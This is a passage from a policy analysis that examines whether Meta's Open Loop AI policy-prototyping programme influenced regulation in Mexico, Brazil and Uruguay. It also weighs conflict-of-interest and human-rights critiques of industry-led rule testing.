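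UNESCO's assessment is a good place to look for a citation because it surveys Mexican AI policy and draws on more than 250 people and organisations. Its chapters on regulation and privacy don't mention Open Loop, and its bibliography lists nothing by Open Loop or Meta. It credits C Minds, but for collaborating on a 2018 study in preparation for a national AI strategy.

The Inter-American Development Bank helped to run the Mexican programme, so its later work might build on it. In 2024 the bank planned a US$3.2 million project to help companies in five countries, including Mexico and Uruguay, adopt standards for responsible AI. In *Inteligencia artificial responsable para el crecimiento en America Latina y el Caribe*, Carrasco, Narita and colleagues list the bank's earlier AI projects but do not include Open Loop. They do credit the bank's work in Colombia with influencing policy there, leading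 to a national policy and an ethical framework for AI. However, most of the listed projects are ones the bank financed, and Open Loop may not have counted as one.

The closest match is in the AI rules that the state of Jalisco issued for its own administration in July 2024. A passage reproduced by gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026) requires the state to explain its AI systems in a way that users and other interested parties can understand. Open Loop's advice on clear communication is almost the same. That advice could have reached Jalisco through C Minds and the bank, which worked with the state's government through fAIr LAC Jalisco. But the bank based fAIr LAC on the OECD's principles, as Carrasco and colleagues explain, so the two texts may have a common source.

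Mexico still has little federal AI law for Open Loop to have influenced. In May 2026 it had no AI-specific law, according to Chambers, although legislators had introduced about 200 proposals in recent years and about 70 were pending. The Senate's AI commission announced in April 2026 that it was preparing a bill and a national strategy, but by May it had published no text to check for Open Loop's ideas. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Mexico* reports that an earlier proposal, published for discussion in April 2025, includes transparency, fairness and human oversight among its principles, but these are too general to trace to any particular source.

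In January 2026, Mexico's science ministry and federal digital agency issued the non-binding Chapultepec Principles, under which nobody should automate a decision that they cannot explain. This goes further than Open Loop's summary, which recommends that companies provide explanations but doesn't cover what they should do when they have none. In the same month, a federal court set binding standards for AI tools in judicial proceedings, including transparency and explainability. The court cited the EU's ethical guidelines, the EU AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Chambers doesn't mention any influence from Open Loop.

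The data protection law of March 2025 comes closer to the programme's subject. It lets people object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as the lender's refusal to give Lucía a loan. But the wording follows a 2017 law on data held by public bodies, which predates Open Loop.

### The rule on platform work

Mexico's labour reform of December 2024 includes a transparency rule whose origin is better documented. The rule requires ride-hailing and delivery platforms to give their workers a written policy on how algorithms assign and manage work. A courier can use the policy to find out, for example, whether turning down orders leads to fewer offers.

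The reform came 16 months after Open Loop's Mexican report and covers a kind of automated decision-making, but the president proposed it as a labour measure, after years of campaigning by couriers and drivers. Spain had also required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions.

Mexican bills come with a published statement of reasons, and the committees that examine them publish reports. If the drafters relied on Open Loop, they would probably have said so in those documents. Unless someone finds such a reference, the labour campaign is a much better explanation.

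### The abolition of INAI

INAI can no longer apply anything it learned from the programme. A constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished it along with several other autonomous bodies, which the government considered costly and redundant. INAI closed in March 2025, when new laws on data protection and access to information took effect.

CMS and Chambers report that the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Governance now enforces data protection law. A new body within the ministry, Transparencia para el Pueblo, took over INAI's work on access to information in the federal government.

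The main loss is independence. Michener and Kwoka (2025) describe INAI as a "much-emulated" commission whose decisions were practically impossible to appeal. The ministry is part of the executive, so someone who objects to how a federal agency uses their data must now complain to another part of the same government. This matters less in a dispute with a private lender like Lucía's.

The reform abolished both INAI and the telecommunications regulator, IFT, which UNESCO had named as institutions whose existing powers could help Mexico govern AI. Latinoamérica21's *The new digital agency and the risk of making citizens invisible* (2025) asks whether the digital agency created in the same period will help citizens access information.

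Open Loop could hardly have predicted this in 2021, but the report took two years to appear, which left INAI only about a year and a half to use it.

### Brazil

In Brazil, too, the evidence shows only that public bodies took part as observers. The ANPD has worked on two of Open Loop's subjects, anonymisation and sandboxes, but it started on both before the report came out in April 2024.

The ANPD consulted the public on its draft study of anonymisation in early 2024, before Open Loop published its report. The draft's risk-based approach can't have come from the report, though the ANPD could have picked up ideas while observing the test. It didn't need the test for those ideas, because Brazil's data protection law had contained the "reasonable efforts" standard since 2018. The ANPD had also opened a consultation on its AI sandbox in October 2023, six months before Open Loop recommended sandboxes.

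Brazil's national AI bill also began before Open Loop's test there had finished. It grew out of a draft that a commission of legal experts gave the Senate in December 2022, which already provided for sandboxes and a right to an explanation of AI decisions. The right to an explanation would be poor evidence of influence in any case, because the Brazilian programme tested guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, not on explaining AI decisions.

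The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. A month before the Senate vote, the ANPD opened a consultation with 15 open-ended questions on AI and data protection. Covington & Burling's *Brazilian Government Opens Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2024) notes that the draft bill would have made the ANPD the country's AI regulator and that the answers might shape the changes it sought. Those answers could also be checked for Open Loop's ideas.

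The ANPD acted against Meta less than three months after the Open Loop report, although observing the programme could also have made it more lenient towards the company. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train generative AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) a day.

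The ANPD's preliminary view was that Meta lacked a suitable legal basis, gave users too little information, made it too hard to object and failed to protect children's data. On 30 August it let the training go ahead under a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' data until the ANPD decided the matter.

This is good evidence that the ANPD was still willing to act against Meta. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since nobody knows whether the ANPD would have set a higher fine or harsher conditions had it not observed the programme. The ANPD was also only an observer, so its conduct is a poor guide to how a regulator behaves after working closely with Meta on a test.

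### Uruguay

According to Open Loop, Uruguay's authorities collaborated on the programme, and AGESIC also leads the country's work on AI strategy. A programme like this should be most likely to change policy where the agency that helps with the test also helps write the policy.

The most promising candidate for such influence is article 75 of Law 20.212. *Agenda Digital Uruguay 2025*, an AGESIC presentation by Maneiro, lists it under controlled test environments, meaning regulatory sandboxes. The law dates from November 2023, seven months after the PETs test ended but before the test's report recommended sandboxes. The report therefore can't be the source, though AGESIC's experience of the test could be. However, several countries already had sandboxes by then, and an interest in experiments could equally have led AGESIC both to the test and to article 75. It would take a statement from AGESIC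 or a passage in the parliamentary record to settle the question.

Open Loop's influence on Uruguay's national AI strategy for 2024 to 2030 is also hard to trace, since a general commitment to privacy or responsible AI could have come from almost anywhere. For an earlier strategy, on AI in digital government, the Uruguayan government put the draft out for public consultation, answered the contributions and included some of them in the final text, according to Carrasco and colleagues. If AGESIC had answered Open Loop's five recommendations in the same way, anyone could see which it accepted and why.

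### Should Meta be testing these rules?

The main objection to Open Loop is that Meta helps to write and test rules that may later bind Meta or its rivals. The lack of traceable influence makes this objection less urgent but doesn't resolve it. Meta could benefit without falsifying anything, because it helps to choose which rules to test, what to measure and which results to emphasise. A test that carefully measures what explanations cost companies, but not how they help people like Lucía, will tend to make a rule look worse than it is.

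Meta could also gain from a strict rule. Suppose that complying takes 500 hours of work a year, whatever a company's size. That is about 5% of total working time at a start-up with five employees, but a negligible share at Meta. A large company can therefore sincerely call such a rule workable even though it would hurt smaller competitors. This doesn't show that Meta biased the Latin American tests, but readers can't rule it out from summaries that omit the companies' feedback.

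Open Loop defends its work partly by arguing that regulators need evidence from practice. When it announced its Asia-Pacific report, it stressed that it had recorded companies' experiences as they received the prototype and tried to follow it. Regulators do need such evidence. Companies will lobby against inconvenient rules anyway, and their claim that a rule is unworkable is more credible if they have tried to follow it.

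The other part of the defence is that Meta doesn't work alone. Singapore's regulators were partners in the Asia-Pacific programme, and the prototype was based on their framework, which limited Meta's control over the text. This argument is weaker for Mexico, where Meta, C Minds and the bank developed the prototype themselves. Partners only limit Meta's influence if they can do things it dislikes, such as choosing the participants or publishing a dissenting view.

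The bank recognises a similar risk in its own later project. Carrasco and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which companies join for commercial or reputational reasons without a real commitment to responsible AI. Their remedy is rigorous assessment with validation by third parties. (The project's main executing body is Adigital, a Spanish association of more than 500 digital companies, so the bank hasn't kept industry at arm's length either.)

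Open Loop could easily adopt the same remedy. A regulator could choose the companies, a university could write the evaluation, and both could publish the feedback without names. Meta could still pay for the test and supply engineers. If the test then showed that companies couldn't follow a rule, people who distrust Meta would have much less reason to doubt the result.

### Transparency as a right

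Better evaluation wouldn't satisfy the digital rights groups working on this subject in Mexico, which want transparency that people can enforce rather than tested guidance. Two of the most prominent are ARTICLE 19, an international organisation that defends freedom of expression, and R3D, a Mexican digital rights group.

Open Loop's Mexican test concerned companies, whereas ARTICLE 19 (2025) deals with algorithms in the public sector. Its analysis of Mexico covers constitutional law, legislation and the rules for buying new technology. Governments buy many of their AI systems, and if a contract doesn't require the supplier to disclose how a system reaches its results, a public body may be unable to explain its own decisions.

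R3D (2025) contrasts a human rights framework with risk-based approaches. A risk-based rule places more duties on systems that could do more harm, so a system with a low average risk may escape most of them. A rights-based rule starts with what the state owes each person, so harm to one person, such as being wrongly flagged as a criminal, matters even when the average risk is low.

R3D also applies the state's obligations from a system's conception, when a government can still decide not to build it, to its suspension. Open Loop's companies were already using AI, so the question was how to explain it. Tests with volunteer companies also cannot cover some of the most serious uses. For example, R3D points to a November 2025 reform that lets the Mexican navy use AI in military operations in cyberspace.

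Lucía's lender can ignore Open Loop's advice without consequence, but if it broke a legal duty to give reasons, she could complain to an authority with the power to order an explanation or impose a fine. An unclear duty would also do more damage than unclear advice, because companies could be fined for misreading it, so enforceable rules need testing even more than voluntary ones do.

Trade secrecy is one obstacle to such rules, and R3D discusses its conflict with transparency. UNESCO says the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada limits governments' power to demand source code and algorithms. However, the agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts in specific cases. A lender can also tell Lucía that two late payments counted against her without revealing any code.

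*Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) also calls for equal participation by groups that earlier AI initiatives in Mexico left out, including platform workers. A policy prototype could include these groups. For instance, couriers could read a delivery company's draft policy on its algorithms and try to work out from it why the app had stopped offering them orders.
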